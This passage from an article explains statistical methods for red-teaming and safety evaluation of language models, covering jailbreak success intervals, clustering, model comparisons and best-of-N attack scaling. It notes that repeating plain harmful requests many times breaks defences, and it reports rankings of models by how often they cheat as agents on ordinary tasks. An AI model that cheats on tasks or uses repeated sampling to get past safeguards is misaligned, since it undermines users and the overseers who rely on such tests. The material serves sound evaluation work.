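For 50 requests, this bound is 5.8%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, the bound is about 3/*n* for all but the smallest tests, which gives 6% for 50 requests. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and Kaur credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

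Finding no failures in 50 requests is therefore compatible with a true failure rate of about one in 17. The 5.8% bound is lower than the 7.1% in the table because it is one-sided. It puts the whole 5% risk of error on the upper end, while the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals allow 2.5% at each end. Either is fine if the tester says which one they used.

Reducing the upper bound on a failure rate by a factor of ten takes about ten times as many requests, and a single failure along the way raises the bound. According to Kaur, no failures in 520 requests gives a bound of 0.57%, or one in 174, and no failures in 2,100 gives 0.14%, or one in 701. A tester needs 299 requests without a failure to get the bound below 1% and 2,995 to get it below 0.1%. How much a run with no failures should change someone's mind also depends on what they believed beforehand.

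### A 100% failure rate

The same arithmetic applies when every attack succeeds. On January 31, 2025, the network company Cisco and researchers from the University of Pennsylvania published a test of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. The test, which cost less than $50, used 50 requests drawn at random from HarmBench, a public list of 400 harmful behaviors. They ran an automated attack on each request at temperature zero, and all 50 attacks succeeded. Fortune (2025) and other outlets reported the 100% failure rate alongside 26% for OpenAI's o1-preview.

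Cisco gave no confidence interval for R1's failure rate. The normal approximation would have given 100% to 100%, and the Wilson interval is 92.9% to 100%. This uncertainty does not undermine the finding that R1 had almost no resistance to this attack, since a true rate of 93% would be nearly as alarming.

The same test gives weaker support for finer comparisons. SecurityWeek reported that R1 was the only model with a 100% failure rate and that the others, apart from o1, ranged from 36% to 96%. With 50 requests, 96% is 48 failures, two fewer than R1, and its Wilson interval is 87% to 99%. The gap between R1 and o1-preview is clearer, because 13 failures in 50 give an interval of 16% to 40%, far below R1's. Cisco also broke the results down by six types of harm, with about eight requests in each, and even 8 failures out of 8 would give an interval of 68% to 100%.

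Cisco's test is also one of the few that used a random sample of requests, although only from HarmBench. The interval for that list can be slightly narrower because 50 of the 400 results are already known. An exact calculation in the style of Clopper and Pearson gives at least 374 failures out of 400, or 93.5%. This bound holds however the 400 behaviors were chosen, but it doesn't apply to requests outside HarmBench. Because of the temperature setting, it also may not quite describe the R1 that people were using.

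### Requests that fail together

The intervals so far assume that the results are independent, meaning that once the overall failure rate is known, the outcome of one request doesn't help predict the outcome of another. Red-teaming lists often break this assumption. A tester may write 20 templates and fill in each one with 25 different crimes. If a template works against the model once, it will probably work again, so the second success adds less information than the first. Statisticians call a group of related requests, such as the 25 from one template, a cluster.

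The usual correction has two ingredients, the average number of results in a cluster, *m*, and the correlation between results in the same cluster, *ρ*. If *ρ* is 0, results from the same template are no more alike than any others. If *ρ* is 1, they are always the same. The design effect is

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

and dividing the number of results by it gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent results that would carry the same amount of information.

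With 25 requests per template and a *ρ* of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 500 requests provide about as much information as 147 independent ones. If the model fails on 30 of the 500, or 6%, the ordinary standard error is 1.1 percentage points and the corrected one is 2.0. If *ρ* were 1, the 500 requests would provide only as much information as 20 independent ones.

Clustering can have a large effect in practice. Miller computed both standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests of ability. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the test's 9,622 questions carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which puts each of 250 mathematics problems into ten languages, the ratio was 1.88, which implies a *ρ* of about 0.28. On the reading test RACE-H, it was only 1.10. These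 are not red-teaming tests, and the values for attack templates may differ, but there is no obvious reason to expect smaller ones.

Miller's method needs no separate estimate of *ρ*. It takes every pair of results in the same cluster, multiplies their differences from the overall average, and adds the products to the ordinary variance. If results in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. But the method still relies on the normal approximation and has the same weaknesses. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated clustered data, and found that neither the ordinary nor the clustered normal interval reached its stated coverage in small samples. Only a Bayesian model that represented the clusters explicitly reached its stated coverage at every sample size.

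Kaur advises against putting the effective sample size into the Clopper-Pearson formula, because the formula is defined for a whole number of independent trials and the effective sample size is usually a fraction that comes from an approximation. It is better to report the exact interval for the actual counts next to one from a model that allows for the clustering. *PACE* (2026), a study of security controls for AI agents, uses a Wilson interval for attack success by case. Where several attacks share a task, it resamples whole tasks so that related results stay together.

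Clustering also makes zero failures weaker evidence of a low failure rate. Suppose that all 50 requests come from five templates and that requests from the same template always have the same outcome. Then 0 failures in 50 requests is equivalent to 0 in 5 independent requests, and the exact upper bound on the failure rate is 45% instead of 5.8%. This is an extreme case, but any positive correlation within clusters makes zero failures more likely for a model with a given failure rate.

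Conversations are clusters too. Conley and Chang report 6,986 multi-message attacks from 1,456 conversations, or nearly five per conversation, but compute their margins of error as if every attack were independent. For Claude Opus 4.5, which failed on 11.16% of about 466 attacks, that gives a margin of 2.9 percentage points either way. If *ρ* within a conversation were 0.5, the margin would be 4.9 points. Conley and Chang do not report *ρ*, so nobody outside Cisco can tell which margin is more accurate. The problem is worse in an adaptive campaign, where each message is based on the reply to the last. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred such messages has run only one trial.

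Repeated attempts at a single request also form a cluster, which is why they add so little information. For the model that fails half the time on 12% of requests, *ρ* between attempts at the same request is 0.47. Ten attempts at each of 50 requests therefore give about as much information as 96 independent results. A tester who treated them as 500 independent results would report a standard error of 1.1 percentage points instead of the correct 2.4.

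### Four of 328

The system card for Claude 2 shows how this can go wrong in a published figure. In Kaur's reading, Anthropic tested the model on 328 requests held out of training, and four of its responses were judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That is a rate of 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. These figures are valid estimates of the share of requests on which the model failed.

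But the card also says that Anthropic sampled five responses to each request, for a total of 1,640. Most users would probably want to know what share of responses are harmful, since responses are what they receive. Kaur points out that the card does not give the figures needed to compute this share. If a request counted as a failure when any of its five responses was harmful, the four failed requests produced between 4 and 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total. Dividing 4 by 1,640 would give the lowest figure in that range, with an exact interval of about 0.07% to 0.6%, which looks precise but mixes a count of requests with a count of responses.

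The card's one clue about the clustering is that about half of the sampled responses were affected in one of the four cases, so after one failure on that request, another was far more likely than the overall rate would suggest. Publishing the number of harmful responses for each of the 328 requests would have shown how strong the clustering was, without further testing. Claude 2 is long obsolete, but Kaur's preliminary review of nine public disclosures by AI developers found only one result with both an exact number of failures and an exact total, and none with enough information to correct for clustering.

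## Telling two models apart

A test large enough to put a useful limit on one model's failure rate can be far too small to compare two models. A run of 299 requests without a failure is enough to put one model's rate below 1%. But to have a good chance of telling a model that fails 1% of the time from one that fails 0.5% of the time, a tester needs about 3,679 requests for each, according to Kaur.

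Part of the reason is that both measured rates contain luck. When the two tests are independent, the variances add, so the standard error of the difference is

SE(*B* − *A*) = √(SE(*A*)² + SE(*B*)²).

If two models' failure rates are estimated independently and have equal standard errors, the standard error of the difference between the rates is about 40% larger than either one. The difference is also often smaller than the rates themselves, and detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many requests.

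### Overlapping intervals

If the confidence intervals for two models' failure rates don't overlap, the gap between the rates is almost certainly too large to be luck. Many people compare models by checking for overlap, but the intervals can overlap even when the gap is too large to be luck.

The difference between two failure rates can be statistically significant even when their 95% intervals overlap. Suppose both rates have the same standard error. Each interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of its rate, so the intervals overlap if the rates are less than 3.92 standard errors apart. But the difference is significant once it exceeds 1.96 × √2, or about 2.77, standard errors. For example, if one model fails on 12 of 200 requests and another on 26 of 200, the Wilson intervals are 3.5% to 10.2% and 9.0% to 18.4%. They overlap, but the usual test gives a p-value of about 0.02, which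 is below the conventional significance threshold of 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the two true rates were equal.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that two models differ because one's measured rate falls outside the other's 95% interval. This ignores the random error in the first rate. With equal standard errors, two equally safe models would appear to differ about 17% of the time.

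Fisher's exact test, which doesn't rely on a bell curve, is suitable for comparing model A's 3 failures in 50 with model B's 8. It calculates how often the split would be at least as uneven as 3 and 8 if the 11 failures were distributed at random among the 100 responses. This probability, the p-value, is about 0.2, so a tester could not rule out that A and B are equally likely to fail.

### Using the same requests for both models

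Fisher's test treats the two sets of responses as unrelated, but A and B received the same 50 requests, some of which are harder to refuse than others. If both models tend to fail on the same requests, an unusually hard list raises both failure rates but has little effect on the gap between them. A paired analysis uses this by comparing the models one request at a time.

Score each request as B's result minus A's. The difference is 1 if only B failed, −1 if only A failed, and 0 if both failed or neither did. Let *b* be the share of requests on which only B failed and *c* the share on which only A failed. The average difference is *b* − *c*, which is the gap between the two failure rates. The average squared difference is *b* + *c*, because 1 and −1 both have a square of 1. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, so the paired standard error is

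SE = √((*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²) / *n*).

For a given gap, the standard error depends on how often the models disagree. A request that both models fail adds to both failure rates without adding to *b* or *c*.

Miller gives the general version, which also covers scores other than 0 and 1:

Var(paired) = Var(unpaired) − 2 Cov(*x*_A, *x*_B) / *n*.

Here *x*_A and *x*_B are the two models' failure probabilities on a request, and their covariance is positive when the models tend to fail on the same requests. Only these probabilities appear in the last term because the luck in A's response is independent of the luck in B's. In Miller's example, the scores contain no response luck, and the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5. Pairing then cuts the variance by a third without requiring any more responses.

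If one model fails 3 times and the other fails 8 times, they can have 0, 1, 2 or 3 failures in common. The p-values below come from the exact version of McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results that are either 1 or 0.

| Both failed | Only B failed | Only A failed | Standard error (points) | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 3 | 6.5 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 5.8 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.13 |
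| 3 | 5 | 0 | 4.2 | 0.06 |

McNemar's test uses only the requests on which the models disagreed. If the models were equally likely to fail, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, as likely to be a failure by A alone as by B alone. The second row has nine disagreements, and B alone failed in seven of them. Nine coin tosses give seven or more heads 9.0% of the time. Doubling that, to allow for splits at least as uneven in the other direction, gives a p-value of 0.18.

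Even the last row, where B failed on every request that A failed on and five more, does not reach significance, and no other arrangement of 3 and 8 failures would. With five disagreements the smallest possible p-value is 0.0625, so a tester needs at least six, and if there are exactly six, they must all be in the same direction. The bell-curve method would misleadingly count the last row's 10-point gap as significant, because it is 2.4 standard errors.

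Repeated attempts help more in a paired comparison than in measuring one model's rate. Pairing removes the noise from shared difficulty, so a larger share of what remains is chance variation in the responses, which repeated attempts reduce. Suppose A fails half the time on 12% of requests, and B fails half the time on those and on another 20%. Their true rates are 6% and 16%. With 50 requests tried once each, the paired standard error is 5.5 points. With ten attempts at each request, it falls to 3.2, so 50 requests would usually be enough to tell the models apart.

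A paired analysis needs each model's result on each request, so someone with only two published failure rates can't do one, even if both developers used the same list. Miller recommends that anyone who evaluates two or more models publish the paired differences, their standard errors and the correlations between scores. Publishing which requests each model failed on would be better still. Developers may have good reasons to keep dangerous requests private, but they could identify each request by a code number instead of publishing its text.

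### How many requests a comparison needs

The power of a test is the chance that it detects a real difference of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80%. For two models tested on separate requests, the number each model needs is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*_A(1 − *p*_A) + *p*_B(1 − *p*_B)) / (*p*_B − *p*_A)²,

where 1.96 sets the significance level at 5% and 0.84 sets the power at 80%. If the true rates are 6% and 16%, this comes to about 150 requests per model. With 50, the power is only a little over a third, and lower with an exact test. Most testers who ran the 50-request comparison would therefore find no significant difference, even though B really fails more than twice as often.

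Pairing reduces the number of requests needed. About 140 shared requests are enough if the models disagree as they do in the second row of the table, and about 75 if B also fails every request that A fails. A tester rarely knows the overlap beforehand, so 150 is a sensible number to plan for.

Low power also means that significant results tend to exaggerate the difference between two models. With 50 requests per model, the smallest gap that can be significant under Fisher's test is 12 points (0 failures against 6), so if the true gap is 10 points, every significant result will overstate it. If ten laboratories run this test and only those with significant results publish, every published gap will be too large, even if none of them made a mistake.

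The number of requests needed rises steeply as failures become rarer. To detect that a fix has halved a failure rate, a tester needs about 430 requests per version if the rate started at 10%, about 4,700 if it started at 1%, and about 47,000 if it started at 0.1%. Differences between well-defended models are therefore the hardest to establish, and buyers are often choosing between such models.

### Kaur's audit of eight test suites

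Kaur computed the statistical power of eight widely used test suites, assuming harm rates of 1% for one model and 0.5% for another. Each calculation used 8,000 simulated tests at a 5% significance level. AdvBench, with 520 harmful prompts, had a power of 22.6%, and HarmBench, with 400, had 18.7%. Power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for SafetyBench, with 2,100. None reached 80%, which would take about 3,679 prompts per model in a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement, or 4,670 in a two-sided test.

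On AdvBench, a model with a 1% failure rate would fail about five times on average, and one with a 0.5% rate two or three times. With counts this small, a developer who had halved the failure rate would not be able to show the improvement in more than three out of four tests.

Kaur's audit used assumed harm rates, not measurements of real models, and applied the same rates to every suite, so only the number of prompts varied. The suites also measure different things. XSTest's 250 safe prompts are used to find models that refuse too much, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions about safety. Kaur acknowledges all this and says the figures do not rank the suites by quality. The figures support the narrower conclusion that a few hundred prompts are too few to compare models that rarely fail.

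At a harm rate of 8%, half of the suites had adequate statistical power to detect a halving of that rate. The same list of prompts could be inadequate with a weak attack that succeeds 1% of the time but adequate with a strong one that succeeds 8% of the time.

The audit overstates the number of prompts needed by treating the two models' results as unrelated, although testers normally give both models the same prompts. In the best case, where the safer model fails only on prompts that the other one also fails, pairing the results by prompt would cut the number from 3,679 to about 1,230, which is still more than twice the length of AdvBench. However, the power figures also assume that prompts are independent, which can make the required number too low. If the prompts come in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 and the required number nearly doubles.

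### "No significant difference"

Finding no significant difference in safety between a new model and an older one does not show that the two are equally safe, though developers sometimes report this result and readers take it that way. The smaller the test, the more likely it is to miss a real difference. With five requests per model, 0 failures against 3 is not significant (p = 0.17), although the measured failure rates are 0% and 60%.

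The confidence interval for the difference is more informative. For A and B, a 95% interval built from their two Wilson intervals runs from about −3 to 23 percentage points. The data are compatible with B being slightly safer than A, and also with B failing on 23 more requests per hundred. The difference is not statistically significant, but that is a very poor reason to treat the two models as interchangeable.

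Equivalence testing is the standard way to show that two rates are close. The tester first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The usual procedure then runs two one-sided tests, one for whether B is worse than A by at least the margin and one for the reverse. If both possibilities are rejected at the 5% level, the tester can claim equivalence within the margin. This amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. Drug regulators use the same approach to decide whether a generic medicine is close enough to the original.

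With an equivalence test, a small sample weakens the developer's claim that two models are equivalent instead of helping it. The confidence interval from a small sample is too wide to fit inside any reasonable margin, so the developer needs a larger sample to claim equivalence.

If two models both have a true failure rate of 6%, showing that their rates are within 5 points of each other takes about 390 separate requests per model for 80% power, and showing that they are within 3 points takes about 1,070. If both rates are 1% and the margin is half a point, it takes about 6,800. A developer who only needs to show that a new model is not worse than the old one by more than the margin can run just one of the two tests, which reduces the number for a 6% rate and a 3-point margin from about 1,070 to about 775. Pairing can reduce all of these numbers.

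Testers have to choose the margin by judging how much harm the extra failures could do, because statistics alone can't determine it. Three extra failures per hundred might be tolerable if they involve rude language but unacceptable if they involve nerve agents. Testers should choose the margin before seeing the results, because afterward they could pick one wide enough to make almost any two models count as equivalent.

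Conversely, with hundreds of thousands of attempts, a gap of a tenth of a percentage point may be statistically significant but too small to affect anyone's choice of model. Reporting the confidence interval for the difference avoids both misunderstandings because it shows readers how large the gap might be.

### Rankings of many models

Ranking models involves comparing many pairs. Twenty models form 190 pairs, and the 54 models on Gray Swan's list for chemical weapons form 1,431. If 20 models were all equally safe and a tester compared every pair at the 5% significance level, about nine or ten pairs would appear to differ by luck.

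The top and bottom of a ranking are especially misleading because which models end up there partly depends on luck. Suppose ten models all have a true failure rate of 6% and a tester tries 50 requests on each. The best model will typically have a measured rate of 2% and the worst 12%. The worst would then appear to fail six times as often as the best, even though all ten have the same true rate.

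The Bonferroni correction, which is the simplest, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With 190 pairs, each p-value would have to be below 0.05/190, or about 0.00026. This limits the chance of even one false claim to 5%, but it is stricter than necessary.

Sture Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's correction and detects more real differences. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Suppose four comparisons have p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.040. The thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The third p-value is above its threshold, so the tester claims a difference only for the first two comparisons, even though the fourth p-value is below 0.05. Bonferroni's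 correction would have accepted only the first.

The number of comparisons depends on the question. A company that has already narrowed its choice to two models makes one comparison and needs no correction, even if the table lists 54. But if it picked those two because they had the largest gap in the table, it has in effect compared every pair and needs to correct for all those comparisons.

Corrected comparisons also show how uncertain each model's rank is. A model's best plausible rank is one more than the number of significantly safer models, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly less safe. If two of 20 models are significantly safer than a given model and five are significantly less safe, its rank could be anywhere from 3 to 15. A table that gave this range would be much more accurate than one that gave a single rank, such as 8, though less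 satisfying to read.

Counting wins across several tests is no more reliable. In an example invented by Miller, a model called Dreadnought beats one called Galleon on two of three mathematics and coding tests, but neither difference is statistically significant. Galleon wins the third test by 2.5 points, and that difference is significant.

### Gray Swan's cheating rates

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which Gray Swan launched in December 2026, also ranks 20 models by how often they cheat as agents on ordinary tasks. Nobody attacks the models in this test, but the same statistics apply as for a red-teaming failure rate. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and, according to Faisal, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates.

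Each rate is an average over 25 scenarios, which Faisal says are spread over 11 environments. Each variant was run five times, so each model had at least 125 runs. The number was probably higher, because Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 both have a rate of 4.1%, and 125 equally weighted runs can't produce a rate between 4.0% and 4.8%. Some scenarios presumably had more than one variant.

The exact number of runs matters less than the number of scenarios, because runs of the same scenario form a cluster. The lowest rates also come from very few cheating runs. If every scenario had a single variant, cheating in one of a single scenario's five runs would produce Astra's 0.8%.

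Faisal gives one interval, 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, but doesn't state its confidence level. If it is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 1.7 points, which is roughly what 140 independent runs would give.

Two rough calculations show which gaps are large enough to trust. The middle column of the table below assumes that every model's rate is as precise as one from 140 independent runs. The last column is a worst case, which assumes that each model either always or never cheats in a given scenario and that the two models cheat in as few of the same scenarios as possible. It uses the paired formula with *n* = 25. All figures are in percentage points.

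| Comparison | Gap | Standard error with 140 independent runs | Standard error in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%) and GPT-6.2 Sol (1.1%) | 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%) and Claude Fable 5.2 (4.1%) | 3.3 | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (4.1%) and Gemini 4 Neon (8.0%) | 3.9 | 2.8 | 6.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (4.1%) and Claude Opus 5 (14.1%) | 10.0 | 3.4 | 8.3 |
| Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%) | 11.9 | 5.9 | 18.4 |
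| Claude Fable 5.2 (4.1%) and Grok 4.7 (50.9%) | 46.8 | 4.5 | 11.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%) | 62.0 | 4.2 | 10.0 |

With 25 scenarios, the gap between two models must be at least about 2.1 standard errors to be statistically significant in a single planned comparison. The largest gap among all 190 pairs must be at least about 4.3 standard errors to pass the first step of Holm's method.

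The gap between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash is more than six standard errors even in the worst case, so it passes easily. The gap between Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7 is about ten standard errors on the first calculation and four on the second, so it is also secure unless the worst case is close to the truth. Anyone choosing between a model near the top of this list and one of the bottom two can rely on the order, at least for tasks like these.

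The order of the leading models is not established. One cheating run in a scenario with a single variant would change a model's rate by more than the gap between Astra and Sol. Astra's lead over Fable 5.2 is less than two standard errors. Astra's rate of 0.8% is below the interval for Opus 5.5, which has the same rate as Fable 5.2, but that comparison ignores the uncertainty in Astra's rate.

The finding that OpenAI and Anthropic hold the first seven places has the same weakness at the cutoff. Gemini 4 Neon is 3.9 points behind Opus 5.5, or 1.4 standard errors, so a new set of 25 scenarios could easily put a Google model among the first seven. Faisal writes that the intervals are wide "but the pattern is clear", which is fair for the top and bottom of the list but too strong for this cutoff. Knowing the developer also doesn't tell us much about a model's place, since Anthropic's Claude Opus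 5 is behind Neon, at 14.1%.

The rates for Opus 5.5 and the older Opus 5 differ by about three standard errors on the first calculation. That is good evidence for a customer who wanted to know whether to upgrade, but not enough for someone who searched all 190 pairs for an interesting difference. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, at the bottom of the list, are 11.9 points apart, but this is only about two standard errors because rates are noisiest for models that cheat about half the time.

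Results for each scenario could improve both calculations. All the models presumably faced the same 25 scenarios, so a paired analysis would probably give smaller standard errors than the middle column if most models tend to fail in the same scenarios. Scenarios within an environment may also resemble one another, in which case the real clusters are the 11 environments. Faisal reports that Gray Swan publishes its data for each model and environment for free, so anyone can compare two models' rates in each environment and see whether the gap appears in most of them or comes from only one or two.

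## How the number of attempts changes the rate

In the running example, each model got one attempt at each request, and A failed on 6% of requests and B on 16%. But an attacker who gets a refusal can try again. Suppose that A has a 6% chance of failing on every attempt at any request, while B always fails on 16% of requests and never on the rest. With three attempts per request, A would fail at least once on 16.9% of requests, and with ten attempts, on 46%. B's rate would stay at 16%. A is therefore safer than B only if the attacker makes one or two attempts per request.

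The one-attempt rate is the share of requests on which a single attempt succeeds. The rate at *k* attempts, which papers often write as ASR@*k*, is the share of requests on which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds.

### The spread across requests

If an attempt at a particular request succeeds with probability *p*, the model withstands it with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, the model withstands all *k* of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the probability of at least one success is

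1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

For a request that fails 2% of the time, this is 18% after ten attempts and 87% after 100.

The rate for a whole list is the average of this formula over the requests, and it depends on how the failures are spread among them. The one-attempt rate does not show this spread. All three models in this table have a one-attempt rate of 2%.

| How the model fails | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
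|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of the time on every request | 2% | 18% | 87% | 100% |
| 10% of the time on 20% of requests | 2% | 13% | 20% | 20% |
| Always on 2% of requests | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The first and last rows are the extremes. If attempts are independent and the one-attempt rate is *p*, the rate at *k* attempts can be anywhere from *p* to 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For 100 attempts and a one-attempt rate of 2%, the range is 2% to 87%.

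Most of the difference between the one-attempt and many-attempt failure rates comes from requests that rarely cause a failure. A request that causes a failure once in 1,000 attempts on average adds almost nothing to the one-attempt rate, but someone who tries it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of causing at least one failure.

### 392 responses against one

A published comparison of two attack methods, which Chouldechova and colleagues criticized, shows how much the number of attempts can change the success rate. Both methods were tested against Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. The first had a success rate of 0.89, based on 392 responses from which a scoring model picked the most promising for the judge. The second had a rate of 0.31, based on a single response after 500 steps of refining the attack on each request.

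If a single attempt at a request succeeds 1% of the time, 392 attempts will produce at least one success 98% of the time. The 0.89 is therefore not evidence that any single attempt was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues say it would have been fairer to score the second method on the best of 392 of its 500 steps.

They also reran part of the study on two Llama 2 models, using 100 requests and 49 responses per request at each of many settings. The one-attempt rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate rose steadily as the responses became more random. More randomness made success less likely on many requests, but on others it turned almost no chance of success into a small one. These changes roughly cancelled out in the one-attempt rate, but the small chances added up over 49 attempts and raised the best-of-49 rate.

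Repeating an unmodified request can work about as well as a purpose-built attack. An earlier study compared 17 attack methods, each given about 50 attempts per request, with a baseline that sent each unmodified request once. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline's success rate was 0.31 and the best method's was 0.88. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unmodified requests 50 times each at a high temperature, the rate reached 0.83. They used a different judge, so 0.83 and 0.88 are not strictly comparable, but most of the other methods scored below 0.6. Crediting an attack method's design for its success over 50 attempts therefore requires first checking that it beats 50 plain repetitions.

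### Predicting the rate at 1,000 attempts

Making 1,000 attempts at every request takes a lot of computation. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called SABER that predicts the result from a smaller test. SABER assumes that each request has a fixed success probability and that attempts at it are independent. It also assumes that the probabilities of different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Two numbers, α and β, set the curve's shape (this α is unrelated to the estimand α in the threat model). The one-attempt rate is the distribution's average, α/(α + β).

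For large *k*, the share of requests that withstand every attempt is then approximately

1 − (rate at *k*) ≈ *C* × *k*^(−α),

where *C* is a constant that depends on α and β. The reason is that after *k* attempts, the requests still unbroken are mostly those with a success probability below about 1/*k*. Near zero, the height of the Beta curve is proportional to *p*^(α − 1), so the share of requests below 1/*k* is proportional to *k*^(−α).

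Making ten times as many attempts multiplies the share of requests still unbroken by 10^(−α). If α is 0.3, about half of those requests remain unbroken, and if α is 0.8, only about a sixth do. By the paper's own formula, a larger α means that the remaining requests are broken faster, although one passage in the paper states the opposite.

A simpler method would estimate each request's success probability, *p*, from the test and put it into 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. This works badly when successes are rare. A request with a success probability of 0.5% has a 61% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts, and the simple method would then predict that it never succeeds, although 1,000 attempts would produce at least one success 99% of the time. SABER avoids this by fitting one curve to all the requests, so the requests with one or two successes help estimate how many others would succeed with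 more attempts. To predict the share of requests still unbroken after 1,000 attempts, its most accurate version multiplies the share unbroken after 100 by (100/1,000)^α.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 HarmBench requests, using 12 combinations of three attack methods, two target models and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts at each request to find the actual rate at 1,000 attempts, then predicted that rate from only 100. SABER's predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the simple method. In one combination, the actual rate was 92.6%, while SABER predicted 89.4% and the simple method 77.2%.

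SABER can also estimate how many attempts an attacker would need to break a given share of requests. For one combination, it predicted from a test of 200 that breaking 95% of requests would take 466 attempts, and the actual number was 484.

The Beta curve passed a test of fit in nine of the 12 combinations. Feng and colleagues attribute the other three to borderline results or to an unusually large number of requests with success probabilities near 0 or 1. The predictions were still accurate, which suggests that an imperfect fit has little effect on them over this range.

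Predictions for far more attempts than were tested are riskier. Under a Beta curve, every request has some chance of failing, so the predicted rate eventually approaches 100%. A filter that always blocks certain requests would keep the real rate below that. Feng and colleagues describe an extension that includes a share of unbreakable requests, but it is hard to tell from 100 attempts whether a request never fails or fails once in 10,000 attempts. Their experiments support predictions for ten times the number of attempts tested, but not a thousand times.

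### When rankings reverse

In the same experiments, the ranking of two attack methods reversed as the number of attempts grew. Against GPT-4.1-mini, judging from the fitted curves, a model trained to write attacks had a one-attempt success rate of about 27%, compared with about 15% for a simpler method that makes random changes to the text. Within 15 attempts the simpler method had overtaken the attack-writing model, and at 1,000 attempts it led by 93% to 75%.

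Reversals between target models matter more for comparing safety. Feng and colleagues' results contain one, which they do not discuss. The table shows the rates for the simpler attack method against two target models, according to each of the two judges. The one-attempt rates again come from the fitted curves.

| Judge | Attempts | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's own classifier | 1 | 15% | 5% |
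| HarmBench's own classifier | 1,000 | 92.6% | 97.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini as judge | 1 | 13% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini as judge | 1,000 | 88.6% | 88.0% |

According to the HarmBench classifier, Llama fails about a third as often as GPT-4.1-mini on one attempt but more often at 1,000. The fitted curves cross at roughly 50 attempts. The evidence for this reversal is weak. After 1,000 attempts, about 12 requests had still not produced a failure from GPT-4.1-mini, compared with four for Llama, and a different list of requests might remove the reversal. With the other judge, the models finish almost level, so Llama's large advantage on a single attempt is gone by 1,000 with both judges. One case is too little to show how common such reversals are.

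Two defenses around the same model can differ widely in how often a single attempt succeeds, yet fail on a similar number of requests after many attempts. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two defenses on Google's Gemma-2-9B. Individual attempts succeeded 0.2% of the time against one and 4.4% against the other, about a twentyfold difference. After 100 attempts at each of 100 requests, the first defense had failed on 12 requests and the second on 10, which is too close to rank them.

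### Repeating ordinary safety prompts

Repeated attempts can also come from ordinary use, because a popular model receives similar requests from many people. Its developer may want to know how many harmful responses to expect. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) adapts a method that engineers use to find faults in electronics. The adapted version, called APST, repeatedly sends ordinary safety prompts without disguising them.

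Broadwater tested four models on about 90 prompts from 18 risk categories of AIR-BENCH, a public safety benchmark. In an initial test, each prompt was sent three times at temperature zero, and the average safety scores ranged from about 0.77 to 0.99. In a longer test, each prompt was sent 100 times at the same temperature, and every model failed at least once on more prompts than in the initial test.

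That drop was almost inevitable, because a prompt that produces a harmful response 2% of the time has a 94% chance of producing none in three attempts but only a 13% chance of producing none in 100. The expected share of harmful responses is the same in both tests. The longer test mainly gives a better estimate of how often each prompt produces a harmful response.

The share of attempts that fail is the right quantity for the developer's question, because multiplying it by the number of uses gives the expected number of failures. In Broadwater's test, 5.4% of responses from Google's Gemma 3N were harmful, compared with 1.3% from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Over 100,000 uses of prompts like these, that means about 5,400 harmful responses from Gemma 3N and 1,300 from GPT-OSS-20B. The ratio between the two models' failure rates depends heavily on what counts as a failure. It is 4.2 for harmful responses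 alone, 11.4 if other failures to refuse also count, and 2.5 if gibberish counts too.

The rate at *k* attempts measures how often a persistent attacker would succeed. The relevant *k* depends on the threat model. Feng and colleagues argue that attackers can automate thousands of attempts. Anthropic replies, in effect, that real attackers usually cannot make many attempts without a growing risk of detection. Each is right about some situations. A company that hosts a model can close a suspicious account, but nobody monitors a person who runs a downloaded model at home.

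### Several attempts in system cards

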